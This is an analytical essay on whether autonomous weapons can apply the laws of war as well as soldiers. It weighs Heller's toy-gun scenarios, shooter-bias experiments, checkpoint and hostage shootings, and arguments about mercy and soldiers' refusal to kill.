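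Soldiers judge hostile intent mostly by outward signs, such as a raised weapon or a car that does not slow down. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Sassóli (2014) argued that a fighter never knows another person's intent and has no duty to inquire into it. In the same passage, which Heller quotes, he wrote that fighters respond only to "objective indications of the danger a person represents". But a soldier who misreads the mother is most likely to kill her under this test, because it allows him to act within seconds on how things seem to him.

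Sassóli, a law professor in Geneva who had seen people commit many violations in actual conflicts, thought machines might have an advantage here. People often kill to avoid being killed. A robot has no survival instinct, so it can wait to use force until the last moment, when it may be clear whether the target is legitimate. The advantage is greatest when the robot is the only thing at risk. If it is guarding a patrol, waiting too long could get soldiers killed.

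### Three versions of the toy-gun case

Sassóli also replied to Human Rights Watch's example. In his view, even if the mother is inciting her children to hate the soldier, and the children are crying out in hatred and really want to kill him, the soldier may not fire "if it was apparent that the pistols were toy guns". Toy guns will not hurt him, so the family's feelings do not matter, and he can reach the lawful decision without empathy. But this reply assumes the soldier can see that the guns are toys, and Heller examines what happens as they become harder to recognise.

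If the guns are recognisably toys, Heller agrees with Sassóli that the only question is what kind of object the children are holding. It is unlawful for a soldier to shoot someone they know is holding a toy, because pointing a toy at a soldier is not direct participation in hostilities. Heller thinks machines are well suited to telling toys from real guns, and finds it hard to believe that an autonomous weapon would mistake one for the other more often than a soldier would.

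Heller next supposes that the toys are perfect copies of AK-47s, which probably neither a soldier nor a machine could tell from real ones, but that the mother shouts something like "put your toys down". Her words are then the best evidence that the children are harmless. Heller expects a machine to understand them at least as well as a soldier would, and better if she speaks a language the soldier doesn't know. This assumes that the weapon can pick out her voice over the noise of battle and understand her dialect. It would also have to decide whether to believe her, since an insurgent could shout the same words to make a patrol lower its guard.

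In the final scenario, the toys are realistic and the mother shouts nothing as clear as "toy" or "play". Heller concedes that a soldier would have an advantage here. A weapon might be just as good at seeing that she looks afraid and not angry, but a soldier would better understand that she is more likely to be afraid of a terrible misunderstanding than to be protecting two young insurgents. Heller also says there is "no question" that a soldier would be better at recognising the children's behaviour as play.

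How much this concession matters depends partly on how often such cases arise. Heller writes that the target's intent will not matter in most combat situations, but he gives no count, and the proportion where it does matter must vary from war to war. It would be low in a naval battle, but a patrol among villagers who dress like the insurgents could have to judge intent every day. Human Rights Watch was writing about wars of that kind.

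The concession supports the claim that lawful targeting sometimes requires inferring intentions, but not the claim that only a being with emotions can do so. Heller assumes that the machine could recognise the mother's fear. According to Heller, humans have the advantage because they know what a mother in her position is likely to be afraid of, but general knowledge could supply that understanding.

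Heller also agrees with the critics that machines will never be able to mindread, but the legal argument does not depend on this prediction about technology. If a machine could recognise play from the way children move, or work out from the scene why their mother was frightened, Heller would have less reason to concede that example to the critics.

Heller also concedes only that the soldier has an ability, which he may fail to use. To spare the children, the soldier must see that their mother is afraid rather than angry and that the children are playing, conclude that they are not taking part in hostilities, and lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence. An exhausted, terrified recruit may fail at any of these steps, so the concession favours only a soldier who is thinking clearly.

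### Does the law need human judgement?

In a Harvard National Security Journal symposium on Heller's article, several scholars objected that Heller had oversimplified the law. The legal scholar Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), argues that complying with the rule of distinction requires "contextual and evaluative judgements" about who is a lawful target, as well as recognising and classifying objects. Bo adds that many states acknowledge how hard it is to train a system to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer taking part in hostilities.

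Relying on behaviour still requires interpreting it, as one of Bo's examples shows. Some targeting systems treat regular changes of phone number, combined with other signs, as evidence that a person may be a combatant. A computer can detect these changes without error, but people change numbers for many innocent reasons, so the changes suggest fighting only if we assume something about why people make them. A programmer who builds in that assumption has judged people's intentions in advance, for everyone the system will assess.

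The political theorist Elke Schwarz and the military ethics specialist Neil Renic object more broadly, accusing Heller of separating the letter of the law from its ethos. They argue that the law of war took shape with human agents' capacities and limitations in mind, and that a soldier understands what it means to kill a person even when he does not know who the person is. They also complain that Heller's evidence on weapon detectors comes from a company's promotional video. Their main point is about who should decide to kill. It could be correct even if every rule depended on clothing alone, so it does not show that the soldier has to know what the mother intends.

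Heller replies in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the law itself has a "machine logic". It sorts people and things into opposing categories, such as combatant and civilian or fighting and surrendering, generally by what an observer can see. Heller thinks this makes the law usable, because people are so bad at assessing emotions and intentions that soldiers would break the law far more often if it constantly required them to do so. Heller also challenges Bo to explain why telling a pickup truck from a tank, Bo's own example, should need more than classification.

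The truck and the tank are an easy example for Heller's side. The theft of weapons is harder, because classifying the thief correctly depends on a purpose that may not be visible. Heller repeats in the reply that some cases of direct participation need human judgement, and again cites the boys with toy guns.

The two sides agree more on practice than on theory. Heller would permit an autonomous weapon only in situations where it can comply with the law at least as well as soldiers do, and he accepts that this may be decades away, or may never happen, for close fighting in dense urban areas. A patrol that comes across a family in a crowded street is close to that situation. Heller insists that evidence should decide when this changes, but Bo doubts that comparing human and machine error figures can settle the question, partly because armies publish so little about their own mistakes.

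*Distinction* is only one of the rules. Even when the target is lawful, an attack is illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Heller admits that this comparison will be difficult for machines, and thinks it is difficult for soldiers too. It requires judging the value of different outcomes, so an observer could read everyone's intentions correctly and still get it wrong.

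Another defence of autonomous weapons focuses on the duties of the people who use them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction, which forbids combatants to make civilians the object of attack or to attack indiscriminately. If the duty falls on the people who use a weapon, they may be able to fulfil it by sending the weapon only where there are no civilians, in which case the weapon would not need to understand anyone.

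The ICRC also holds that the duty falls on people, but draws a stricter conclusion. Commanders who activate an autonomous weapon do not know whom or what it will strike, or exactly when. They must therefore judge beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. That may be feasible for warships or radars, which tend to remain military targets, but a person can go from lawful target to protected casualty within seconds. The weapon relies on a general target profile, such as a shape, a speed or a heat signature, and the ICRC doubts that any profile could cover all the ways people show that they are no longer, or never were, lawful targets.

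For these reasons, the ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, and that limits the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It admits that deciding who is protected is "already complex for human decision makers". The ICRC does not mention empathy in this reasoning. Part of its case rests on the limits of what target profiles can capture, which better technology might change. But the ICRC also maintains that human beings must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgment. Better sensors or software would not resolve this objection, because it is about who is responsible for the decision.

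## How well people judge threats when they are in danger

The ICRC wants human beings to judge whom soldiers may attack, and Heller asks what state those people are likely to be in. To make the toy-gun case more realistic, he turns the soldier into a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours, is terrified of dying, and recently saw the enemy kill one of his closest friends from basic training. The fighting around him is noisy, hot and dangerous. The boys with the realistic toy guns are now fifteen, still children but old enough to kill him. To spare them, the soldier must still recognise the mother's fear, see that the boys are playing, conclude that they are not taking part in the fighting, and lower his rifle in time.

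Heller thinks a soldier in this condition is very likely to make a serious mistake somewhere. Even a soldier who got each task right nine times out of ten would get all four right only about 66% of the time, if the errors were independent. This figure is only a rough guide, because real errors would tend to cluster among the most tired and frightened soldiers.

Human Rights Watch argues that a soldier can understand the mother's face and the boys' game through empathy. But deciding whether the boys are directly participating in hostilities takes legal reasoning, and lowering the rifle takes self-control. Requiring all four of these is also a little too demanding, since a soldier who understands nothing about the family but waits will not hurt them.

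The new version changes both the scene and the soldier. Fifteen-year-olds with convincing rifles are harder for any observer, including a machine, to classify than small children. Lost sleep, fear and the death of a friend impair only the human. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, list six common combat conditions that impair people's performance: noise, heat, time pressure, lack of sleep, pressure to perform, and stress. Stress from the threat of harm impairs performance the most. It narrows attention, reduces working memory, and leads people to act without checking the consequences.

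Grief may also affect what the recruit expects to see. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. Heller imagines a soldier who survived an ambush in which the attacker pulled an AK-47 from under civilian robes. The soldier now expects the next person in robes to do the same. A recruit who has just watched a friend die may likewise expect an attack from two boys with rifles.

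### Shooting at pictures

In February 1999 four New York police officers ordered Amadou Diallo, a 22-year-old immigrant from West Africa, not to move. Diallo, who was unarmed, reached into his pocket, and they fired 41 shots and killed him. *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2002) used a simple video game to test whether a man's ethnicity affects such decisions. Players saw a series of empty scenes, such as parks and railway stations, until a Black or White man appeared, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone or a wallet. They had to press one button to shoot him or another to leave him alone. He had a gun in half of the 80 rounds.

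In the first experiment, 40 students had 850 milliseconds to respond. In the second, the researchers analysed the results of 39 students who had 630 milliseconds.

| Average errors per 20 pictures | 850 milliseconds | 630 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Shot an unarmed White man | 1.23 | 2.40 |
| Shot an unarmed Black man | 1.45 | 3.29 |
| Did not shoot an armed White man | 0.70 | 2.46 |
| Did not shoot an armed Black man | 0.40 | 1.48 |

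In the second experiment, students had about a fifth of a second less to decide whether to shoot, and they shot roughly twice as many unarmed men. They were different students with stronger financial incentives, so the shorter time limit may not explain the whole increase. The racial difference in wrongful shots is also uncertain. It was not statistically significant in the first experiment, and in the second it was significant only when Correll and colleagues left out six pictures that had misled unusually many players, including one in which a stripe on a man's shorts could be mistaken for a gun.

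Players might shoot harmless people because they cannot tell guns from phones, or because they need little evidence before they shoot. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates these causes. Let H be the proportion of armed men whom a player shoots and F the proportion of unarmed men, and let z convert each proportion into a position on a bell curve. Then:

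- Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the player tells armed men from unarmed ones.
- The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how much evidence the player needs before shooting. A lower value means less evidence.

In the faster game, the students were almost equally good at telling whether Black and White men were armed, with sensitivity scores of 2.48 and 2.47. But they were willing to shoot Black men on weaker signs of a threat than they required for White men. Their criterion, or threshold for deciding to shoot, was −0.24 for Black men and 0.03 for White men.

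Danger gives people a reason to lower their threshold for shooting, whoever the target is, as the game's scoring illustrates. Players gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. Shooting was therefore 50 points better than holding fire if the man was armed, and 25 points worse if he was unarmed. If p is the probability that he was armed, a player did better on average by shooting whenever 50p > 25(1 − p), or p > 1/3, so the best strategy included shooting some men who were probably unarmed.

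Correll and colleagues chose these points as a weak imitation of a police officer's situation, in which failing to shoot an armed attacker may get the officer killed. The recruit is in a similar position. He could read the mother fairly well, put the chance that the rifles are real at 40%, and still shoot to save himself. Under the law's rule on doubt, he should hold his fire. Fear may make him even less likely to follow that rule. Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021), in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, cite earlier research in which anxious people became more inclined to shoot.

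The players in the first three of the 2002 experiments were undergraduates, and those in the fourth were Black and White adults from the community. Heller mistakenly describes the players as police officers. The Black and White adults showed the same degree of bias. Among the students, bias varied with how strongly they thought American culture portrays Black people as violent, but not with their own prejudice. Sharing a race with the man in the picture apparently did not protect players from bias, which casts some doubt on the idea that soldiers will judge people correctly if they can identify with them.

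Kevin Fleming, Carole Bandy and Matthew Kimble tested American military cadets in 2010, in an experiment that Heller also describes. The cadets saw the face of a White, Black or Middle Eastern man, then briefly saw a man in civilian clothes holding a gun or an ordinary object such as a drill. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. Cadets resemble the soldier in the toy-gun case more than other students do, but they are still in training.

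Later work with experienced people is somewhat more encouraging. Fleming and Porter (2021), in *Shooter Bias in a Weapon Identification Task*, compared police officers with cadets, veterans and civilians, and found that the officers responded fastest and shot the fewest unarmed people. In *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, second-year police cadets came close to the maximum score in video scenarios. However, *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* still found bias in a similar game, in which more than 400 officers and civilians recognised armed Arab men faster and more accurately than armed White men.

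These games may overstate how well people judge threats, because nobody playing them was in danger. They may also understate it, because a soldier can sometimes take cover, shout, or watch for another few seconds, while the students had less than one second and a single picture. The men in the pictures were also armed half the time. On a street where nearly everyone is harmless, a sensible observer would need much more evidence before shooting.

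### Holding a gun while looking for one

A soldier carries a rifle, unlike someone watching from a distance, and Jessica Witt and James Brockmole tested whether holding a gun affects what people see. They asked students to decide quickly whether a man in a photograph was holding a gun or something harmless, such as a shoe. Witt's new employer, Colorado State University (2012), reported that students were more biased towards seeing a gun when they held a toy gun from a games console than when they held a rubber ball.

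Heller calls these results "unequivocal" and infers that soldiers will misperceive objects more often because they carry weapons. But in *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns*, Witt, Parnes and Tenhundfeld (2020) pointed out that the earlier experiments, one of which had only 38 participants, were too small to inspire much confidence. They repeated the test with 212 students, who held a toy gun for half of the trials and a spatula for the other half.

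The measure of bias that the 2012 claim was based on showed no effect this time, but Witt and colleagues did find small differences in speed and accuracy. Holding the gun slowed responses to shoes, relative to guns, by about 6 milliseconds and shifted accuracy in favour of guns by 1.4 percentage points. In another experiment, with a more realistic airsoft gun, the effect on speed appeared even in students who had used guns before.

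An effect this small would rarely change whether the recruit shoots the boys. It could still lead to some deaths across a very large number of encounters if it carries over from students with toys to soldiers with rifles, which these experiments did not test.

### Can training prevent the mistakes?

Adam Biggs, Matthew Cain and Stephen Mitroff studied whether people can learn to hold their fire when they recognise a civilian just as they begin to squeeze the trigger. Their 88 participants were young adults, not soldiers. They played a Nintendo Wii shooting game in which they cleared rooms containing three to nine gunmen and one to five civilians, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*. Those who were worse at stopping a response they had already begun shot more civilians, as did those with more attention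 problems. General restlessness made no difference, according to Duke Today's *Brain Training May Help Avoid Civilian Casualties* (2015), so the researchers attributed the errors more to poor mental control than to physical restlessness.

The researchers then randomly assigned 57 of the participants to three hours of computer exercises, spread over three days. Some practised stopping a response, and the others practised searching for objects on a screen. The group that practised stopping shot fewer civilians afterwards, while the other group did not improve. Duke Today reports that the players who practised stopping also shot more of the right targets, so they had not simply become reluctant to fire.

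Attempts to extend this result have had mixed results. Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, reported that mental training improved the shooting decisions of trained law enforcement officers, who fired live ammunition from their own service weapons. Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, recruited 73 students and gave half of them online practice in ignoring distractions while looking for armed people. Only 49 students finished the main part of the study. The training improved performance on a simple test with arrows but not decisions about whether to shoot.

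Practice at recognising objects, which requires no sympathy for the person holding them, may work better. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of eye-tracking research, describes an experiment with 87 participants. Some spent 20 minutes learning to tell guns from harmless objects, first in still images and then in videos. They averaged an error score of 0.48 on the final test, compared with 1.34 for a group that had practised identifying letters. They also looked at the relevant place sooner.

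Biggs and colleagues studied conditions closer to combat, observing 24 people on a military close-combat course. In one exercise, pairs of trainees shot at each other with non-lethal but painful ammunition. An average of 69 rounds hit each trainee, but immediately afterwards the trainees underestimated this number by 43. They also underestimated the length of the 28-minute exercise by 13 minutes. Trainees whose stress hormones rose more tended to underestimate more.

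Before and after the course, each trainee also had to clear a building in which actors played an armed enemy, an unarmed but aggressive person, and an unarmed passive one. Before the course, 6 of the 24 trainees shot the aggressive person and 2 shot the passive one. Fewer did so afterwards, though having already taken the test may have helped them.

*The role of inhibitory control in shoot/don't-shoot decisions* (Biggs and Pettijohn, 2022) examined which mental abilities predict mistakes in realistic simulations. According to Tactical Science's summary of the study, *Shooting the Wrong Person*, people shot fewer others by mistake if they were better at stopping a response, but skill at detecting emotions did not predict who made these errors. Detecting emotions can help only if the simulated people show emotions that distinguish enemies from civilians, so the result may depend on the scenarios.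 Still, it suggests that the recruit's self-control could matter more for the boys' safety than his ability to read their mother's face.

### Bad feelings at checkpoints

Soldiers at checkpoints in Iraq had to judge the intentions of strangers every day, often with little time and in fear of suicide bombs. In 2019 the political scientist Thomas Gregory published a study of 154 incident reports that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained from the US military. According to Inkstick's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints More Dangerous*, which summarises his findings, an average of one Iraqi civilian a day died or was injured at a military checkpoint between 2006 and 2007.

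The behaviour that led soldiers to shoot was often ordinary. Civilians died after driving too fast, drifting into the wrong lane, walking erratically, avoiding eye contact or becoming agitated when stopped. Frightened people do many of these things. Human Rights Watch warned in 2025 that a robot might mistake fear for a threat, and soldiers at these checkpoints sometimes did the same.

When investigators asked for the facts, soldiers talked about bad feelings, gut instincts and a tense atmosphere. Gregory argues that assumptions about race and gender shaped these feelings before the civilians arrived. A man only had to be of military age to make troops uneasy, especially where there had been earlier attacks. Human Rights Watch says people can use their emotions to judge intentions. These soldiers did so, but the emotion they used was their own anxiety. They needed to understand how the checkpoint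 looked to the driver, and having emotions did not guarantee that understanding.

Investigators decided in more than three quarters of the cases that the soldiers had followed the rules of engagement. This is weak evidence that the soldiers had judged the people they shot correctly, because the rules let them respond to a threat as they perceived it, even if they were completely wrong about the driver.

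On 18 January 2005, in the northern Iraqi town of Tal Afar, American soldiers on foot patrol at dusk fired warning shots at an approaching car, then fired at the car itself when it did not stop. They killed Hussein and Camila Hassan, who were in the front. The couple's children were in the back, and one of them suffered a severe spinal wound. The shooting became widely known because the photographer Chris Hondros was there. A driver who hears shots in poor light may speed up to escape, which is also what a suicide bomber would do. The soldiers showed compassion once they saw the children, treating the injured and taking them to hospital, but they had fired before they knew who was in the car.

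### A boy with a toy gun and three hostages

The closest real parallel to the toy-gun case is the killing of Tamir Rice, a twelve-year-old who had been playing with a replica pistol that fired plastic pellets. A police officer shot him in a park in Cleveland, Ohio, on 22 November 2014, within about two seconds of arriving. A man who had called the police had said that the gun was "probably fake" and that its owner was probably a juvenile, but the dispatcher did not tell the officers. With that information, they could have known what Human Rights Watch hoped a soldier would learn through identification, and with a few more seconds they might have seen it for themselves.

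In 2015 and 2016, American police shot dead 86 people who were holding toys, pellet guns or other imitation firearms, according to a Washington Post count. Most were adults, and some had pointed the imitation weapon at others or threatened them. The count leaves out people whom police wounded, and those with imitation weapons whom police recognised as harmless or disarmed.

Police officers usually share a country and a language with the people they meet, as did the soldiers who killed three Israeli hostages in Gaza City on 15 December 2023. Yotam Haim, Alon Shamriz and Samer Talalka had escaped their captors. They approached the troops without shirts, and one carried a white cloth on a stick. The Israeli army's inquiry found that a soldier took them for a threat and opened fire. Two died at once, and the third fled into a building. Commanders ordered the troops to hold fire so they could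 identify him, but two soldiers did not hear the order over the noise of a tank and shot him when he came out.

Several days earlier, soldiers nearby had heard someone calling for help in Hebrew and thought it was an attempt to lure them into an ambush. The army concluded that the deaths were preventable. Its chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said that the soldiers had acted without malice and done what seemed right to them at the time.

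The hostages' signals were clearer than anything the mother does in the toy-gun case. It does not take much empathy to recognise a white cloth or a cry in one's own language. But the soldiers expected deception, so even good evidence looked suspicious to them. Commanders who were present reacted differently and saw reason to stop the shooting. The last man died because their order did not reach everyone who had a rifle.

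### What the recorded mistakes leave out

Trabucco and Heller write that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan, citing a 2018 report by Larry Lewis of the research organisation CNA. Taken literally, that total would include the many civilians the Taliban killed with bombs. The figure makes more sense as a share of the civilian casualties that American and allied forces caused, which Lewis had studied earlier.

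Some of those mistakes resemble the toy-gun case. In one that Trabucco and Heller take from Lewis, American soldiers saw a group of people in an area from which the enemy had attacked before. Because the soldiers saw no headscarves, they concluded that the people were men. They also mistook the metal objects the people were holding for guns. The people were women and girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The soldiers killed one and injured four. All five were between six and seventeen years old.

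Other misidentifications have little to do with reading a person's expression. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had been expecting a suicide attack from a car of the same make and model as the one it struck, and operators ignored signs that did not fit, including unexpected people moving around the compound. Heller also recounts the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, in which the attackers took the building's arches as confirmation that it was a Taliban base, although arches are common in the region. More attention to contrary evidence might have prevented both attacks.

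First impressions can mislead trained operators even in a calm laboratory. Heller describes an experiment in which operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system judged whether aircraft on a screen were friendly or hostile. When the signs conflicted, misleading information misled operators more if it came early in an aircraft's track. A soldier who notices a rifle first and hears the mother only later may make the same kind of error.

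A defender of human judgement can accept all these cases and still deny that soldiers are bad at recognising harmless people. Armies investigate deaths, but they rarely write a report when a soldier raises a rifle, realises that he is looking at a child, and lowers it. Gregory's 154 reports describe people whom soldiers shot, not the drivers who passed through the checkpoints safely. The soldiers' error rate cannot be calculated because nobody recorded how many harmless people they encountered.

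Suppose that one in every thousand people who approach a checkpoint is an attacker, and that soldiers shoot every attacker but also one in every thousand harmless people. Out of a million people, they would shoot 1,000 attackers and 999 harmless people. About half of the people they shot would be harmless, even though the soldiers had judged 99.9% of harmless people correctly. A machine that shot one in every hundred harmless people would shoot ten times as many of them, and no one could learn that from the record of the soldiers' mistakes.

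The same problem affects figures on friendly fire, which Trabucco and Heller offer as evidence that soldiers often misidentify targets. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost, or 77%. The percentage is so high partly because the enemy destroyed only eight. To calculate how often American crews mistook their own side for the enemy, we would also need to know how many times they identified a friendly vehicle correctly. Biggs and colleagues likewise write that 11% of deaths from lethal force involve police firing on an unarmed person. This figure leaves out most encounters with the police, which end without a death.

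The close-combat course is an exception, because the researchers know that all 24 trainees met both unarmed people. Before their training, a quarter of them shot the aggressive one. With so few trainees, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 47%. The trainees had entered the building expecting to find an armed enemy, and there was one inside, whereas a patrol that walks through a village every morning meets a very different mix of people.

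Missing records may also hide failures. Soldiers who kill a farmer they mistake for an insurgent may report an enemy dead, and if nobody investigates, the mistake never appears in the figures. Some soldiers also kill civilians deliberately, which is not a failure to recognise them. Even with a low error rate, encounters can be so frequent that soldiers still kill or injure one civilian a day.

Trabucco and Heller admit that nobody has systematically compared soldiers with autonomous weapons on the tasks that the law requires. They propose dividing each scene into those tasks, such as telling a sickle from a rifle, and measuring how well people and machines perform each one. For the toy-gun case, researchers would need to show people and machines many harmless families and some real attackers, and the people would have to be tired and under stress.

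## Compassion towards people who may lawfully be shot

Even a soldier who judged every threat correctly would meet people he could lawfully kill. Human Rights Watch hopes that compassion will sometimes stop him from killing them. Heller thinks that compassion protects very few people in war, and that fear and anger cause far more harm than compassion prevents.

### Three people a soldier might spare

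In Human Rights Watch's example, a child in a combat zone points a gun. The rules on targeting make no exception for age, so a child is a lawful target while fighting for an armed group. If the child has merely found the gun, rules of engagement would usually still let a soldier fire in self-defence. Human Rights Watch suggested capturing the child or advancing another way, but both take time. A soldier behind a wall can wait, but one in the open may die if he hesitates, or see the child shoot the person next to him.

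Heller retells a real case that the philosopher Michael Walzer discusses in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, some British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring day so much that he had not noticed he was exposed to their fire. He was neither wounded nor surrendering, so they could lawfully have shot him. They debated whether to shoot and decided to scare him away instead. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

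The sergeant had a point, although part of the downside came from how the soldiers spared the man. If they had kept quiet, he might have wandered off without learning anything. A fatal shot could also have revealed their position to any Germans who heard it.

*Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes a case from Afghanistan with a much younger target. In the spring of 2004, a team of US Army Ranger snipers, including Scharre, hid on a mountain near the Pakistani border to watch for Taliban fighters. A girl of five or six came up from the village with two goats and walked slowly around the team, often glancing at them. The snipers heard chirping and thought she was whistling to the goats. They later realised the sound came from a radio and she had been reporting their position. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. The Rangers saw them coming and killed some, but the gunfire brought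 out the whole village, and the team had to call for help to get away.

Scharre writes that killing the girl would have been legal, because the law is based on what people do and sets no minimum age. If her reports helped the Taliban to attack the team, she was probably directly participating in hostilities while she made them. The Rangers suspected that she was scouting but had not recognised the radio, so they were not knowingly sparing someone who was guiding an attack.

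Letting her go led to a gunfight that could have killed members of the team, but shooting her would also have alerted the village. The Rangers later discussed what to do in a similar situation, and thought they might detain a civilian who came close and search for a radio. Nobody suggested shooting the child. They all knew it would have been wrong, and "No one needed to appeal to empathy", Scharre writes. Soldiers can apparently hold fire because they are convinced that shooting a child is wrong, without first feeling pity for a particular child. That conviction may itself have come from caring about children.

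### The freedom not to pull the trigger

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, bases an objection to autonomous weapons on this kind of restraint. Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, calls it the Argument from Human Agency. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A soldier with orders to kill can refuse to carry them out, and soldiers have often held their fire.
2. People program an autonomous weapon to attack a category of target, such as enemy combatants, and the weapon picks out individuals within that category.
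3. Once the weapon has picked someone, it attacks, because there is no longer a person present who could think again.
4. Replacing soldiers with such weapons therefore removes the last chance to revise a decision to kill.

One objection is that enemy combatants have no right to be spared, so taking away their chance of being spared does not wrong them. Leveringhaus answers that it is often better not to kill someone even when killing is permissible. Many combatants die through bad luck before they have harmed anyone, as the German at Anzio nearly did. But in earlier work that Heller quotes, Leveringhaus wrote that mercy may be inappropriate towards a genocidal militia about to commit a massacre.

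Since soldiers do not owe their enemies mercy, Leveringhaus accepts that other benefits could outweigh its loss. A large reduction in casualties might justify using autonomous weapons, but the argument leaves open how large it would have to be. Suppose soldiers in a campaign would kill a hundred civilians but spare ten enemy fighters out of mercy, while autonomous weapons would kill fifty civilians and all ten fighters. Using the weapons would save forty more people overall, a strong reason to prefer them for anyone who accepts such trade-offs. If the weapons would instead kill ninety-five civilians, five more people would die overall than with soldiers, and the case for the weapons would be much weaker.

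Soldiers can also use their freedom to disobey to do harm. Leveringhaus mentions Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage among civilians. Bales had no orders to kill them, just as the soldiers at Anzio had no orders to let the German go. A fair assessment of the value of human agency has to count both kinds of disobedience.

### Refusing criminal orders

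Some critics value soldiers' freedom to refuse orders mainly because commanders may order them to kill civilians. Heller quotes the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who argued that a weapon without moral judgement cannot resist an immoral order as a soldier might. Refusing an order to kill civilians is a legal duty as well as an act of mercy, and compassion could give a soldier the courage to do it.

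*Virtuous Leadership in Combat* (Redgwell, 2023) offers some support for this from Afghanistan. Redgwell found that compassion, justice and prudence helped a small group of front-line leaders deal with moral problems under severe stress, and that their decisions sometimes conflicted with orders. However, a study of a few leaders who acted well cannot show how common such leaders were.

Heller replies that soldiers can also carry out criminal orders, and seem much more likely to do so than to refuse. He points to the Early Warning Project, which listed 20 conflicts in which armed forces or groups were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. He also cites a study in which 59% of extremely sleep-deprived Norwegian military cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants.

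We cannot tell from the number of murdered civilians how many soldiers refused to kill them. If a commander orders a hundred soldiers to shoot villagers and ninety refuse, the other ten can still kill everyone. Refusal may therefore save nobody unless those who refuse also stop the others. The Norwegian study measures obedience more directly. About four in ten cadets were unwilling to shoot despite their exhaustion, a substantial minority but too few for civilians to rely on.

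Designers might also program weapons to block unlawful attacks, but an article from the University of Southern Denmark argues that stopping people from breaking the law is different from enabling them to comply with it.

### What mercy towards an enemy costs

Guarini and Bello, whose chapter inspired the toy-gun case, claimed that the laws of war require compassion. Heller considers this plainly wrong about enemy combatants. Soldiers may kill them at any time, except for those who have surrendered or are too badly injured to fight.

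The ICRC takes a somewhat narrower view in its 2009 guidance, saying that soldiers should use no more force against a lawful target than the circumstances require. This would favour capturing someone when soldiers can do so without extra risk. Some military lawyers deny that the law requires this. If the ICRC is right, the law might have favoured searching the girl Scharre describes over shooting her. But even this rule is about what force is necessary, and a soldier can follow it without feeling anything for the other person. Heller's reply therefore succeeds against Guarini and Bello, but it does not affect Leveringhaus's argument, because Leveringhaus never claimed that the law requires mercy.

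Heller also questions whether mercy towards enemy soldiers is desirable. The German at Anzio might later have executed Allied prisoners or murdered Jews. And if enough soldiers spared enemies they could lawfully kill, their side would lose the war, which would be bad if it was defending itself against aggression.

The British soldiers could not know what the man would do later. Shooting him would certainly have killed someone, while sparing him would lead to deaths only if he went on to kill people who would otherwise have lived, and the German army might have replaced him if he had died. Still, he was an enemy soldier in an active battle, so there was a real chance he would soon shoot at someone. The sergeant's worry about the trenches was more immediate and did not depend on guessing the man's character.

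Occasional mercy would not lose a war, and Heller thinks that it is rare. Even rare acts of mercy save lives, and autonomous weapons would have to save additional lives to make up for the loss of that mercy. Its rarity therefore doesn't make it too unimportant to count against the weapons, though Heller could argue that it does.

Heller also argues that compassion cannot prevent mistaken killings, the most common way civilians die in combat. He cites an estimate by Gregory McNeal that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. But a soldier who is reluctant to kill even real enemies will also spare some civilians he mistakes for enemies. If the man at Anzio had been an Italian farmer in a German army coat, the soldiers' mercy would have saved him too.

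### Do soldiers naturally resist killing?

Heller quotes a 2018 report in which Human Rights Watch refers to people's "innate resistance to killing". The best-known evidence comes from S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian who interviewed soldiers after battles in the Second World War. According to Sharkey, Marshall claimed in 1947 that only about 15 to 20% of riflemen had been able or willing to fire. The rest did not shoot at enemies they could see or shot over their heads.

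Sharkey acknowledges sharp criticism of Marshall's methods and says the exact percentages may be wrong. The doubts go further than that. In the 1980s the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks showed no sign of the counts needed to calculate such a figure. Sharkey nevertheless thinks other battles support the general finding that many soldiers are unwilling to kill. He draws on the historian Richard Holmes and on Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who writes about killing in war:

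- British soldiers whom Zulu warriors had surrounded fired at point-blank range but scored only one hit for every thirteen rounds.
- At the battle of Wissembourg in 1870, the French fired 48,000 rounds at Germans advancing over open ground and hit 404 of them.
- After the battle of Gettysburg in the American Civil War, 90% of the 27,574 muskets recovered from the field were still loaded, and one had been loaded 23 times.

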